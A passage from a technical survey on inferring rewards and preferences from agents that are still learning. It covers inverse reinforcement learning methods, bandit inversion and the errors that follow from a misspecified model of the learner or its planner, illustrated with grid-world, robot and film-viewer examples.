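The first test applied the exact formula in a small grid world. The learner started with random moves and improved its policy once, which raised its score to 0.72. An agent trained on the inferred reward reached the best possible score, 5.68. In the second test, the observer saw only 1,000 state–action pairs after each improvement and assumed α = 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. Most of the learners also used algorithms other than the one the observer assumed.

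| Learner | Improvements seen | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random improvements | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than three of the learners and slightly worse than the Q-learner, though the gap with the Q-learner was well within the variation between runs. The method can evidently tolerate some errors about the learning rule, at least when the aim is to act well rather than to recover the exact reward.

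Jacq and colleagues then tested simulated robots, whose learners used a policy-gradient algorithm called PPO. They scored the first policy the observer saw as 0 and the last as 1. After training on the inferred rewards, the observer scored 1.54 with a robot arm (Reacher), 1.40 with a running robot (HalfCheetah) and 1.53 with a four-legged robot (Ant). With a one-legged robot (Hopper), it scored −0.99, worse than the learner's first policy. Hopper often falls over early in training, and the researchers suspect that the observer mistook lying on the ground for a goal. The scores above 1 show that training on the inferred rewards improved performance on the true task. But the observer didn't need an accurate reward to beat the learners, because they had stopped before reaching their best performance and it began by copying the last policy it had seen.

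### Several learners at once

When several agents learn together, each one's reward may depend on what the others do. Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi (2023), in *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners*, extend the two-policy formula to this case by treating the other agents' current policies as part of the environment. Their example is self-driving cars from different companies, where one may favour speed and another safety.

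The formula then gives an agent's reward averaged over the other agents' actions, again up to potential shaping. Suppose a car gains 2 by changing lanes if the other car gives way and loses 2 if the other car does not. If the other car gives way half the time, the average is 0, the same as if changing lanes never affected the reward. The observer can tell these two cases apart only by comparing several rounds over which the other car's policy also changes. The observer must know the transition probabilities, γ and α, and must see every agent's actions.

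Caliskan and colleagues also show how the observer can check the inferred reward by using it to predict the agent's next policy. If every predicted log-probability is within δ of the actual one, the averaged reward is correct to within αδ(1 + γ), up to shaping. The first term of the formula contributes an error of at most αδ and the second at most αγδ. With α = γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the total error is at most 0.075.

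The method was tested with two agents on a 3 × 3 grid, where the rewards depended on the distance to a goal and the distance between the agents. The average correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.54 when both agents had the same kind of reward and 0.44 when they had different kinds. Part of this correlation comes from features that the two kinds share. Correlations with the right kind of reward were 0.47 and 0.55, but correlations with the wrong kind were still 0.32 and 0.40. Shaping may have lowered all these figures. The test is therefore only weak evidence that the method can tell one agent's goals from another's.

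### Learners that follow a gradient

Ramponi and colleagues replace soft policy iteration with policy gradient, which has the advantage that the learner's policy does not have to improve at every step. They note that human learners also have setbacks. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights ω.

Let θ_t be the learner's policy parameters at step t. For each feature, the observer works out how the expected discounted total of that feature would change if each parameter changed slightly. These numbers form a matrix G_t with one row per parameter and one column per feature. Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the gradient of the total reward is G_t ω, and the learner's update is

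θ_{t+1} − θ_t = η_t G_t ω,

where η_t is the step size. Everything except ω is known, so each step gives a set of linear equations for the weights. With noisy data, the observer combines the steps by least squares:

ω̂ = (Σ_t η_t² G_tᵀ G_t)⁻¹ Σ_t η_t G_tᵀ (θ_{t+1} − θ_t).

The formula has a unique solution if every nonzero change to the weights alters at least one step. Ramponi and colleagues state a slightly stronger condition, that the sum of the matrices η_t G_t has full rank.

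The film viewer shows how the condition can fail. Suppose they choose by softmax over a score for each genre and start with equal scores, and the features simply record which genre they watched. A gradient step changes the score of genre a by

η p(a) (R(a) − the average reward under the current policy).

With a step size of 0.6, the scores for thrillers, comedies and documentaries change by 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Dividing these changes by 0.6 × ⅓ shows that the rewards are 0.5 above average, average and 0.5 below average, so one step is enough to recover the gaps between rewards. But the matrix has three columns and a rank of two, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the changes in scores. The observer must fix one reward, for example by setting the reward for documentaries to 0. With several states, features that can express potential shaping cause the same problem.

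Without an entropy bonus, this viewer is also a no-regret learner, but the observer can still recover all the gaps because they know the rule and see the scores. Someone who saw only the choices would first have to estimate the scores.

If the step sizes are unknown, the scale of the reward is undetermined. The same changes of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 would result from a step size of 0.3 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Ramponi and colleagues estimate the step sizes and reward weights in turn, finding the best values of one while holding the other fixed, and repeat until neither changes. The step sizes must be positive, so the observer cannot mistake a reward for a penalty. The observer can also work out the relative sizes of the steps. But only the product of step size and reward affects the learner, so Ramponi and colleagues normalise the weights before comparing them.

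The observer usually has to estimate the matrices G_t from a limited number of recorded episodes. Errors in these estimates bias the least-squares solution. Observing more learning steps does not remove all of the error in the theoretical bound, and the remaining part shrinks only with more data about each policy. In the experiments, this bias was too small to notice.

The experiments used a grid with five regions, whose true weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the policy parameters, it could recover the weights from a single learning step with enough recorded episodes, or from several steps with only five short episodes each. The method also worked when the observer had to estimate the policies, and with learners that used Q-learning, soft policy iteration or soft value iteration. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed with the policy-gradient learner and needed more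 steps for two of the others.

The gradient method also succeeded with Hopper, where the earlier method had failed, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Ramponi and colleagues limited the Hopper reward to two features, the distance moved and the size of the action, so their observer already knew roughly what the task rewarded. The earlier method had to search among all the rewards a neural network can represent.

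*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents a more recent method that does not need features. The observer watches a series of agents that start from random parameters and follow noisy gradients. The observer knows the distribution of the starting points and sees the agents' successive parameters, but cannot choose where they go. The method uses this information to run *Langevin dynamics*, a random walk that drifts towards higher rewards. In the long run, the walk visits each point θ with a density proportional to exp(βR(θ)), where R(θ) is the learner's overall score with parameters θ. The logarithm of the density therefore gives R(θ) up to a constant, much as it does for a softmax policy. Splitting that score into rewards for individual actions would take a further step.

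### When only states and actions are visible

An observer can rarely see a learner's parameters, and a learner that updates after every episode may use each policy for only one episode. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by grouping consecutive episodes into bundles and fitting one policy to each bundle. It then trains a neural network to find rewards that explain how the fitted policies change from one bundle to the next. The reward does not have to be a weighted sum of known features.

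The bundle size involves a trade-off. A large bundle contains more data, but the learner's policy changes more while the observer collects it. Let B be the number of episodes in a bundle, H the number of steps per episode and ε the largest change in the policy between episodes. Sivakumar and colleagues bound the average squared error of the fitted policy by

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 log(|Π|/δ)/(BH) + 2ε²(B − 1)²,

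where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ sets the probability that the bound fails. The middle term shrinks as the bundle grows, while the other two increase.

This bound does not explain the success of their experiment, which used γ = 0.999, bundles of 15 episodes and 5,000 episodes in total. With those values, the first term is about 56,000ε. The squared error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.000018. At that rate, the policy could change by at most 0.09 over the whole experiment, which is too little for a learner that starts roughly at random and ends up finding the goal. The bound also limits only the error in the fitted policies, not the error in the reward.

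In the experiment, a learner crossed a 7 × 7 grid to reach a goal worth 20, with penalties of 2 to 5 on the other squares. Once normalised and scaled, the inferred reward correctly showed the goal and the squares along the best route. A new agent trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the original learner. The first 750 episodes were enough to show the rough shape of the reward. The estimates varied most for squares the learner seldom visited.

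The observer must know the learner's learning rate and that it uses REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm. Knowing the size of the learner's neural network also helps. The original policy had 16 hidden units. Assuming 8 or 24 made little difference, but assuming 32 reduced the new agent's average reward to 46.9. Different network parameters can produce the same policy, so changes in a fitted network may not match changes in the learner's.

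The form of the update also matters. Sivakumar and colleagues write it with the immediate reward of each action, whereas standard REINFORCE uses the total reward from that action onwards. An observer who applied their version to a standard learner would tend to infer the expected total reward from each square onwards instead of the reward for being there. For instance, a penalty square just before the goal could appear to have a high reward. An agent trained on the inferred reward might still take the best route on the same grid, but it could choose a poor route if the goal moved.

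## Inferring what the learner believes rather than what is true

While a learner is still learning, the true reward affects its choices only through its estimates. The film viewer's early estimates were 0.2 for thrillers, 0.6 for comedies and 0.4 for documentaries. Suppose these are a second viewer's true rewards, and that viewer already knows them. With β = 2, both viewers have the same choice probabilities. An observer who knew these probabilities exactly could calculate that each viewer currently rates comedies 0.4 above thrillers, but couldn't tell from that evening's choices that the first viewer is wrong about their own taste. The two start to behave differently only once the first viewer has watched some good thrillers.

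Sometimes the observer wants to know the learner's estimates themselves. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) studies the allocation of donated livers to patients in the United States between 1995 and 2020. It describes each possible match by eight features, such as the patient's age and whether they are on life support. If a new guideline gives one feature more weight, a health authority may want to check whether doctors followed it. To do so, the authority needs the weights the doctors acted on rather than the weights that would have been best for patients.

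Hüyük and colleagues propose two methods. The first assumes decision-makers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and estimates the true weights, the initial beliefs and the unseen rewards together. The second assumes only that beliefs change gradually, and estimates only the beliefs. *Inverse Online Learning* (2022) also models changing beliefs, using a neural network that summarises past cases and predicts what outcome the decision-maker expects from each option.

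People can be wrong about the world as well as about their tastes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider someone who takes a long route to a vegetarian café when a nearby noodle shop is closed. The detour suggests that they wanted noodles if they thought the shop was open, but it is no evidence of how much they like noodles if they knew it was closed.

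### Inverting a randomised learner

Petriconi and colleagues infer the gaps between a learner's own estimates, without trying to recover the true rewards. Their starting point is *Thompson sampling*, a popular no-regret algorithm. The learner keeps a probability distribution for the average reward of each action. In each round it draws one value at random from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw, so it chooses each action with the probability that it believes the action to be best. No simple formula turns these probabilities back into estimates. Petriconi and colleagues therefore define a similar family of learners for which one exists. These learners choose action a with probability

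q(a) = v((μ(a) − κ)/σ(a)).

Here μ(a) is the learner's estimate of the reward, σ(a) is the standard deviation that measures its uncertainty, and v is a fixed increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The threshold κ is the same for every action and makes the probabilities sum to 1. If v is the cumulative normal distribution, the learner closely approximates Thompson sampling, but nobody has proved that it is a no-regret learner. For another choice of v, the learner is provably no-regret, with regret of order √(TK) for K actions, up to logarithmic factors.

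The observer can calculate σ(a) without seeing any rewards. If the noise in the rewards is normally distributed and the learner treats the actions separately,

1/σ(a)² = 1/σ₀² + N(a)/α²,

where σ₀ is the uncertainty before the first try, N(a) is the number of tries and α is the standard deviation of the noise. Inverting v then gives the gap between any two estimates, because κ cancels:

μ(a) − μ(b) = σ(a) v⁻¹(q(a)) − σ(b) v⁻¹(q(b)).

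Suppose the film viewer follows this rule with the normal distribution and σ₀ = α = 1. After 26 evenings, they estimate the rewards of the three genres at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Thriller | Comedy | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films watched | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Uncertainty σ | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Choice probability q | 0.610 | 0.245 | 0.145 |
| v⁻¹(q) | 0.28 | −0.69 | −1.06 |
| σ × v⁻¹(q) | 0.07 | −0.23 | −0.53 |

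Subtracting the entries in the last row gives gaps of 0.3 between thrillers and comedies and 0.6 between thrillers and documentaries. These match the viewer's beliefs exactly, but they are 40% smaller than the true gaps.

The probabilities alone would not be enough. The viewer picks documentaries 14.5% of the time partly because they have seen so few. If they had watched 99 documentaries and still had an estimate of 0.2, they would choose one only about once in 800,000 evenings. But under a softmax policy with fixed β, the number of documentaries watched would matter only if it changed the estimates.

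The observer has to know σ₀ and α. If it assumes values for both that are too large by the same factor, every gap it infers is too large by that factor, much as an unknown β leaves the scale of a softmax learner's rewards undetermined. The observer does not need to know the initial estimates, as it would to recover a Q-learner's true reward, because they are part of the belief it is inferring.

### Rounds that are worth inverting

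In practice the observer has to estimate the choice probabilities, and small errors matter most for rare actions, as with the averaging strategy. With the normal distribution, an error of 0.001 in a probability changes v⁻¹ by 0.0025 if the probability is 0.5, and by about 0.04 if it is 0.01.

Petriconi and colleagues therefore measure every gap from the action the learner chose most often over the whole record, and set a minimum probability. A round is *relevant* if the learner takes some other action and both that action and the most frequent one have at least the minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.2, the viewer in the table has a relevant evening whenever they pick a comedy, which happens about a quarter of the time. Documentary evenings don't count, because the probability of a documentary is only 0.145. Thriller evenings don't count either, because thrillers are the most frequent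 choice and the gap between an action and itself is zero.

In a relevant round, the error in the inferred gap is at most

(σ(a) + σ(b)) × L × η,

where η is the largest error in any estimated probability and L is the steepest slope of v⁻¹ over the permitted range, after allowing for errors of that size. If η is 0.01 and the minimum is 0.2, L is about 3.8, so the inferred gap for comedies is wrong by at most 0.022. Raising the minimum lowers L but leaves fewer rounds to invert. The number of relevant rounds also falls as the learner settles on a favourite, and the observer can do nothing about that.

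Petriconi and colleagues add up the errors in the relevant rounds and divide by the total number of rounds. They prove that this average is at most Lη times the sum of two terms, one of order √(log T/T) and one that is roughly the share of rounds in which the learner took an action other than its most frequent one. For a no-regret learner with a unique best action, both terms tend to zero. But the average can be small even when the inferred gaps are inaccurate, because few rounds may be relevant. If 1% of rounds are relevant, an observer who is wrong by 0.5 in each of them has an average error of only 0.005.

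### Estimating the probabilities

One choice says very little about the probabilities behind it. The simplest remedy requires a learner that updates its estimates only after each batch of n rounds, as some large online experiments do. The probabilities then stay fixed within a batch, and the observer can count how often the learner takes each action. With K actions and B batches, every estimated probability is within

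√(log(2KB/δ)/(2n))

of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee for the inferred gaps requires a minimum probability of more than twice this error. For four actions, 20,000 rounds and 95% certainty, the limits are as follows.

| Batch size | Number of batches | Largest error in a probability | Minimum probability must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 0.094 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.064 | 0.13 |
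| 2,000 | 10 | 0.043 | 0.09 |

Larger batches give better estimates, but the observer sees the learner's beliefs at fewer points, and the learner itself learns more slowly.

Petriconi and colleagues simulated these three batch sizes 100 times each, with average rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and a noise variance of 1. The results matched the theory. A higher minimum probability made the inversion more stable but left fewer relevant rounds, and larger batches made the estimated probabilities more accurate. When the observer knew the exact probabilities, it recovered the gaps up to rounding error.

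People revise their opinions more often than every 500 evenings. For learners that update every round, Petriconi and colleagues tried estimating the probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 choices. They offer no guarantee that this works, because the probabilities can change within that window. The estimates generally improved as the learner settled, but by then fewer rounds were relevant.

Petriconi and colleagues also applied the inversion formula to three learners outside the family: Thompson sampling, Maillard sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, a version of softmax choice that randomises more over actions it has tried less. With two or four actions, the errors were largest for Maillard sampling and smallest for Thompson sampling, which forms its estimates exactly as the formula assumes. With eight actions, very few rounds were relevant, and the researchers caution against reading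 the small average errors as success.

These tests favoured the method because the observer knew the exact choice probabilities and the analysis kept only runs in which the learner's probabilities were close enough to those of the assumed family. The tests also set the minimum probability at 0.4, so a round counted only if the learner was almost equally likely to choose either of two actions.

A wrong assumption about the learner's initial uncertainty caused the largest errors early in learning. Suppose the observer assumes that the viewer's initial variance for documentaries was 4 when it was 1. After three documentaries, the observer infers a gap of 0.66 instead of 0.60, and after 99 the mistake has almost no effect. In simulations where the assumed variance for one action was between a quarter and four times the true value, the errors were largest when that action was the best one, because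 its estimate is used to compute every gap.

### When beliefs come to match the true reward

A learner's estimates approach the true rewards if the rewards stay the same, the learner keeps trying every action, and it averages out the noise in its experiences. A softmax learner with fixed β automatically keeps trying every action. The learning-error bound of Abdel Sadek and colleagues relies on the stronger assumption that the estimates do approach the true rewards.

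For learners like those of Petriconi and colleagues, the observer can also judge how far the learner's beliefs may still be from the truth. The uncertainty in the viewer's estimate of the gap between thrillers and documentaries is √(0.25² + 0.50²), or about 0.56. If the viewer's initial beliefs were reasonable, a believed gap of 0.6 is quite compatible with a true gap of 1. The observer could work this out from the number of films watched, without seeing how much the viewer enjoyed them.

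A greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest average reward so far, may never try every action often enough to learn which is best. Chan and colleagues study a robot that tries to help such a learner. In each round the human proposes an action, the robot decides which action to carry out, and only the human sees the reward. A robot that always carries out the human's most frequent proposal would work well if the human knew their own tastes, but it can fail with a greedy learner. For example, a viewer who starts with a few dull thrillers proposes comedies from then on, and the robot soon plays only comedies, so neither finds out that thrillers are better. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems this happens with positive probability, so the average loss per round does not tend to zero.

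The robot can prevent this by occasionally playing each genre regardless of what the viewer proposes, less and less often but without ever stopping. The viewer's averages then converge to the true rewards. If the viewer proposes the genre with the highest average more often than any other, their most frequent proposal eventually becomes the best genre. Chan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a robot that could either act or let the human act. It first tried all the actions so that the human could form good estimates, then watched the human choose, and finally played the action it had inferred to be best.

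### What a learner's reactions reveal

A learner's reactions to rewards can also be informative, even if its beliefs are poor or it has none. Chan and colleagues simulated five kinds of learner choosing among four actions, each of which gave a reward of 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise. After five choices, an observer calculated how plausible the true probabilities were, using either the correct model of the learner or the assumption that the learner knew the best action and sometimes slipped. The first two columns below give the observer's scores as logarithms, where 0 is the score of an observer who has seen nothing. The last two columns show how much a robot trained on each assumption changed the total reward over 50 rounds.

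| Learner | Score, correct model | Score, learning ignored | Change in reward, correct model | Change in reward, learning ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with 10% random choices | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

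For three of the learners, an observer who ignored the learning did worse than one with no data. With someone who knew the best action, the score was 1.55, higher than with any learner.

*Win-stay-lose-shift* repeats an action that has just given a reward of 1 and switches at random after a 0. It learns poorly because it never stops returning to bad actions. But an observer who knows the rule can infer every reward except the latest from its choices. If a viewer following this rule stays with comedies after half of the comedies they watch, they enjoyed half of them. The learner has no estimates for the observer to recover, but its choices reveal as much about the true rewards as a list of its experiences would. With a robot's help, it lost 3.5 in reward over 50 rounds, close to the 3.2 lost by the best unassisted learner, the near-optimal Gittins index strategy. Across 12 learners, those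 whose early choices contained more information about the best action tended to lose less reward when assisted (correlation −0.82).

The robot could sometimes help even with the wrong model of how the human learns. A robot trained to help the mostly greedy learner also increased the reward of the next three learners in the table, but one trained on the Gittins learner reduced the reward of most of them. All the humans were simulated, and Chan and colleagues call the lack of realistic models of human learning an important gap.

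### When a learner reveals more than an expert

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives a simple case where a learner reveals more than someone who has finished learning. An agent has two buttons. Button A usually produces an apple and button B usually produces a banana, but with some probability the fruits are switched. The observer sees the buttons and the fruit, and wants to know which fruit the agent prefers.

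Suppose the preferred fruit gives a reward of 1 and the other −1, and β = 2. A settled agent chooses by softmax over the true average rewards of the buttons. A learner starts with both estimates at 0 and, after its first press, sets its estimate for that button to the reward it received. Its first choice is random, so it gives no information about its preference. If it then gets an apple, it presses the same button again with probability 0.88 if it prefers apples and 0.12 if it prefers bananas. The table shows how much information two presses give on average about which fruit the agent prefers, where one bit would identify the preference with certainty.

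| Chance of a switch | Settled agent | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 20% | 0.79 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 40% | 0.20 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |

At 50% the buttons are equally good, so the settled agent has no reason to prefer either. After getting one apple, the learner wrongly concludes that the button it pressed is better or worse than the other, and which mistake it makes reveals which fruit it prefers. The observer infers this preference from how the agent's behaviour changes after an outcome, so the observer has to see the fruit and know how the agent learns.

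Watching an agent learn can even distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Giles and Chan built a small environment with four candidate rewards that all led to the same settled softmax policy, so the settled agent's behaviour could not distinguish them. When the observer watched a learner at β = 5, it became practically certain of the true reward within 500 episodes. This is consistent with the result that a shaped reward can be indistinguishable from different starting estimates, because the observer knew that all the learner's estimates started at zero.

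Giles and Chan compared a settled agent with a Q-learner in a 5 × 5 grid where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. Two squares each had a whole-number reward from 0 to 4, which gave 25 candidate reward functions. Over 150 runs, the Q-learner could be more informative at β = 2, but the settled agent was more informative at β = 10. More slipping made the settled agent less informative and the Q-learner more informative, possibly because the Q-learner learned more slowly and changed its behaviour more often.

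The experiments also used randomly generated environments with three to six states. An episode from a learner was less informative than one from a settled agent, but over 200 episodes the learner revealed more in total, usually overtaking the settled agent within the first 30. A settled agent keeps taking its preferred route, so later episodes mostly repeat what earlier ones showed. A learner takes many different routes, and its next choices show how it valued each one.

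This advantage depends on the observer knowing that the agent is learning. In the grid, an observer gave the true reward a probability of 4% before seeing any episodes. After 181 episodes at β = 2, the probability was barely higher if the observer had mistaken a learner for a settled agent, or a settled agent for a learner. The early episodes were the most misleading. Giles and Chan think this justifies letting people practise before recording their demonstrations.

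Mistakes about the details of learning harmed the inference less than ignoring learning altogether. Giles and Chan varied λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the learner relies on the rewards that followed an action rather than on its existing estimate of the next state. When the true λ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. Only the most extreme mismatches were about as harmful as ignoring learning. The observer in these tests always knew β and the learner's starting estimates.

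## What goes wrong when the model of the learner is wrong

The methods for inferring rewards all assume that the observer knows how the learner turns rewards into choices, but nobody knows exactly how people do this. Some wrong assumptions do little harm, while others can reverse the inferred preferences in a way that the observer cannot detect from the data.

### Errors in β

A wrong β scales all the inferred gaps by the same factor, so the film viewer's genres stay in the right order. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove a similar result for several states. An observer who correctly assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, and is wrong only about β, still ranks all policies correctly. No other error in this model of behaviour is guaranteed to preserve the ranking.

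The result requires β to be the same in every state. Suppose a viewer choosing between a thriller and a comedy is tired on weekdays (β = 1) and alert at weekends (β = 4), but the observer assumes β = 2 throughout.

| | True gap between thriller and comedy | True β | Chance of a thriller | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 0.8 | 1 | 69% | 0.4 |
| Weekend | 0.4 | 4 | 83% | 0.8 |

The observer correctly infers that thrillers are better on both kinds of evening. But if the service can show only one thriller a week, the observer will put it on a Saturday, where it adds 0.4, instead of a Wednesday, where it would add 0.8.

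Skalse and Abate show that the best action in each state can still be recovered under a much wider range of modelling errors. The agent only has to choose the best action more often than any other and give every action some probability, as the tired viewer does.

An entropy-regularised agent may not choose the optimal action most often. In the fitness-reward example, if we lower the runner's reward for running when unfit from −1.347 to −1.397, someone who acted optimally from the next day on should still run when unfit. But the entropy-regularised runner expects to skip some later runs, and so runs on only 48% of unfit mornings. An observer who assumes the runner is Boltzmann-rational would wrongly conclude that resting is best.

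Even a uniform error in β can mislead an observer who considers only rewards on a fixed scale. Suppose the observer knows that the viewer's favourite genre is worth 1, the second 0.5 and documentaries 0, but not whether thrillers or comedies come first. On the first evening the viewer picks a comedy. With the correct β of 2, the observer should be 73% confident that comedies are the favourite. An observer who assumes β = 10 would be 99.3% confident, and one who assumes β = 0.5 only 56%.

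In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In their simulated grid worlds, overestimating β was worse than underestimating it. They therefore recommend erring on the low side.

They also tested a way to measure β. The person first makes choices under reward functions the observer already knows, and the observer finds the β that best fits those choices. With simulated softmax agents, 20 calibration choices were enough for the observer to do about as well as one who knew β. In a small study with seven people, a fitted β gave better results than a default of 1 when people demonstrated routes through a grid with awkward controls. Fitting β made little difference when people compared two routes, which they did almost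 perfectly.

A fitted β can also compensate for some systematic biases. In the simulations, it helped with people who cared too little about the future, but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The value of β that best fitted these optimists varied with the reward, so a value measured under one reward didn't fit well under another.

Calibration is riskier with a learner, because the observer can mistake ignorance for noise. Suppose the calibration task has three options worth 1, 0.5 and 0, but the person has only begun to learn these values and estimates them at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If the person's true β is 2, an observer who assumes they know the true values will fit a β of 0.4. If the observer then uses 0.4 for a task the person knows well, the inferred reward gaps between options will all be five times too large.

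### Growing consistency or growing knowledge

If β can change over time, an observer may not be able to tell whether the learner is learning at all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention that a rising β could represent fading exploration.

One viewer has a fixed β of 2, starts out thinking that every genre is worth 0.5, and gradually discovers the true rewards. Another knows the true rewards from the start, but chooses at random at first and becomes more decisive over time.

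| Learning viewer's estimates (thriller, comedy, documentary) | Decisive viewer's β | Both viewers' chance of a thriller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.625, 0.5, 0.375 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 1 | 51% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 67% |

Choices depend only on β times the estimates, and this product is the same for both viewers at every stage, so no record of choices can distinguish them. If the decisive viewer's β kept rising to 4, an observer who assumed a fixed β of 2 would conclude that the viewer had discovered a gap of 1 between thrillers and comedies, when the gap had been 0.5 from the start.

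A changing β also distorts the ratios between gaps if the observer pools the whole record. Suppose a viewer who knows their tastes has β = 1 for half the evenings and β = 3 for the rest, and the true gaps between thrillers and comedies and between comedies and documentaries are both 0.5. An observer who applies the averaging strategy with the correct average β of 2 would infer 0.49 for the first gap but only 0.38 for the second.

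Some records do show learning. A change in β scales all the gaps by the same factor, so it can't change their order or ratios. If a viewer first prefers comedies and later prefers thrillers, a rising β can't fully explain the switch.

The timing of changes can also help. A viewer who averages past enjoyment of each genre separately learns nothing about comedies or documentaries from watching a thriller. During a run of thrillers, their odds of choosing a comedy over a documentary should therefore stay the same if β is fixed, but change if β is rising. The observer would need accurate choice probabilities to see this, perhaps by pooling many similar viewers or by reading the probabilities directly from a software agent.

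### Has the learner finished?

The guarantee for the averaging strategy relies on the learner's estimates meeting the learning-error bound f(T), which the observer cannot check because it never sees those estimates.

No finite record can contradict the assumption that the learner eventually converges. For any record of n rounds and any reward function, the learner's estimates could have been wrong by up to D in every round, with the learner discovering the truth in round n + 1. The total error would then be at most nD however long the learner continued, so the average error would tend to zero. The assumption constrains a finite record only if someone also specifies the size of f(T), which is as hard to observe as the estimates.

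The observer can test whether the learner is still changing by comparing the first half of the record with the second. With 10,000 evenings, this would usually reveal a change of two percentage points or more in the share of thrillers. But finding no change does not show that the learner has finished learning, because it may be stuck, like the policy-gradient learner that lingered on its second-best action.

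Strong preferences make mistakes last longer. Suppose a viewer with β = 10 would love documentaries but believes they are worth 0, and correctly values thrillers at 1 and comedies at 0.5. They choose a documentary about once in 22,000 evenings, so the mistake would typically last around 60 years. Until then, their choices would be identical to those of someone who actually dislikes documentaries.

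An observer who can intervene has a better test. If the service plays the viewer a few documentaries and the viewer then starts choosing more of them, the earlier choices reflected a mistaken belief. If the viewer's choices don't change, the low estimate was probably right, although those documentaries could also have been dull.

### A reward and the way it is pursued

So far the observer has been wrong about details of the learner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how the person pursues their goals. They assume the observer fully knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation, so there is no sampling error.

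One way to model a person is with a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some possible reward function.

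This ambiguity is worse than the one from potential shaping. Watching an expert in two suitable environments can remove the shaping ambiguity, but it can't rule out a planner that ignores the reward in every environment.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider three absurd explanations:

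- The person wants nothing, and their planner returns π whatever the reward is.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and greedily maximises it.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do, and greedily minimises their reward.

All three absurd pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the absurd pairs. The argument needs a programming language in which those extra lines are short, and one could invent a language in which they are not. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help.

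Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of human preferences is much more complex than this minimum. It would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, supported by cultural differences in how people judge rationality and by the long failure to find a simple theory.

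The result about opposite rewards does not depend on the conjecture. If a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that does what p would do for the opposite of its input. The second explanation needs only two extra minus signs. For the film viewer, it gives rewards of −1, −0.5 and 0 with β = −2, which describes someone who hates thrillers and tends to choose what they hate. The choices are the same because β times the reward is unchanged.

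We normally exclude this explanation by requiring β to be positive. This is an assumption about people that the observer did not learn from the record and that more data cannot strengthen. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that evidence never changes the relative probability of two theories that always make the same predictions. This hardly matters for physical theories, because we can use either one to make predictions. But a recommender has to act on the reward, and one of these viewers would be better off if the service had no thrillers.

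Watching a person learn does not remove the need for assumptions about their planner, because the learning rule is part of the planner once we treat the whole history as part of the state. Methods that recover rewards from changes in a learner's behavior assume that the learning rule is known, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary.

### Assumptions about human planning

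Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. We could give an observer similar assumptions.

Another approach is to learn the planner from behaviour, starting from a softmax model and adjusting it to fit. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt promising. But Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), who later reviewed that work in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, report its conclusion that general biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge.

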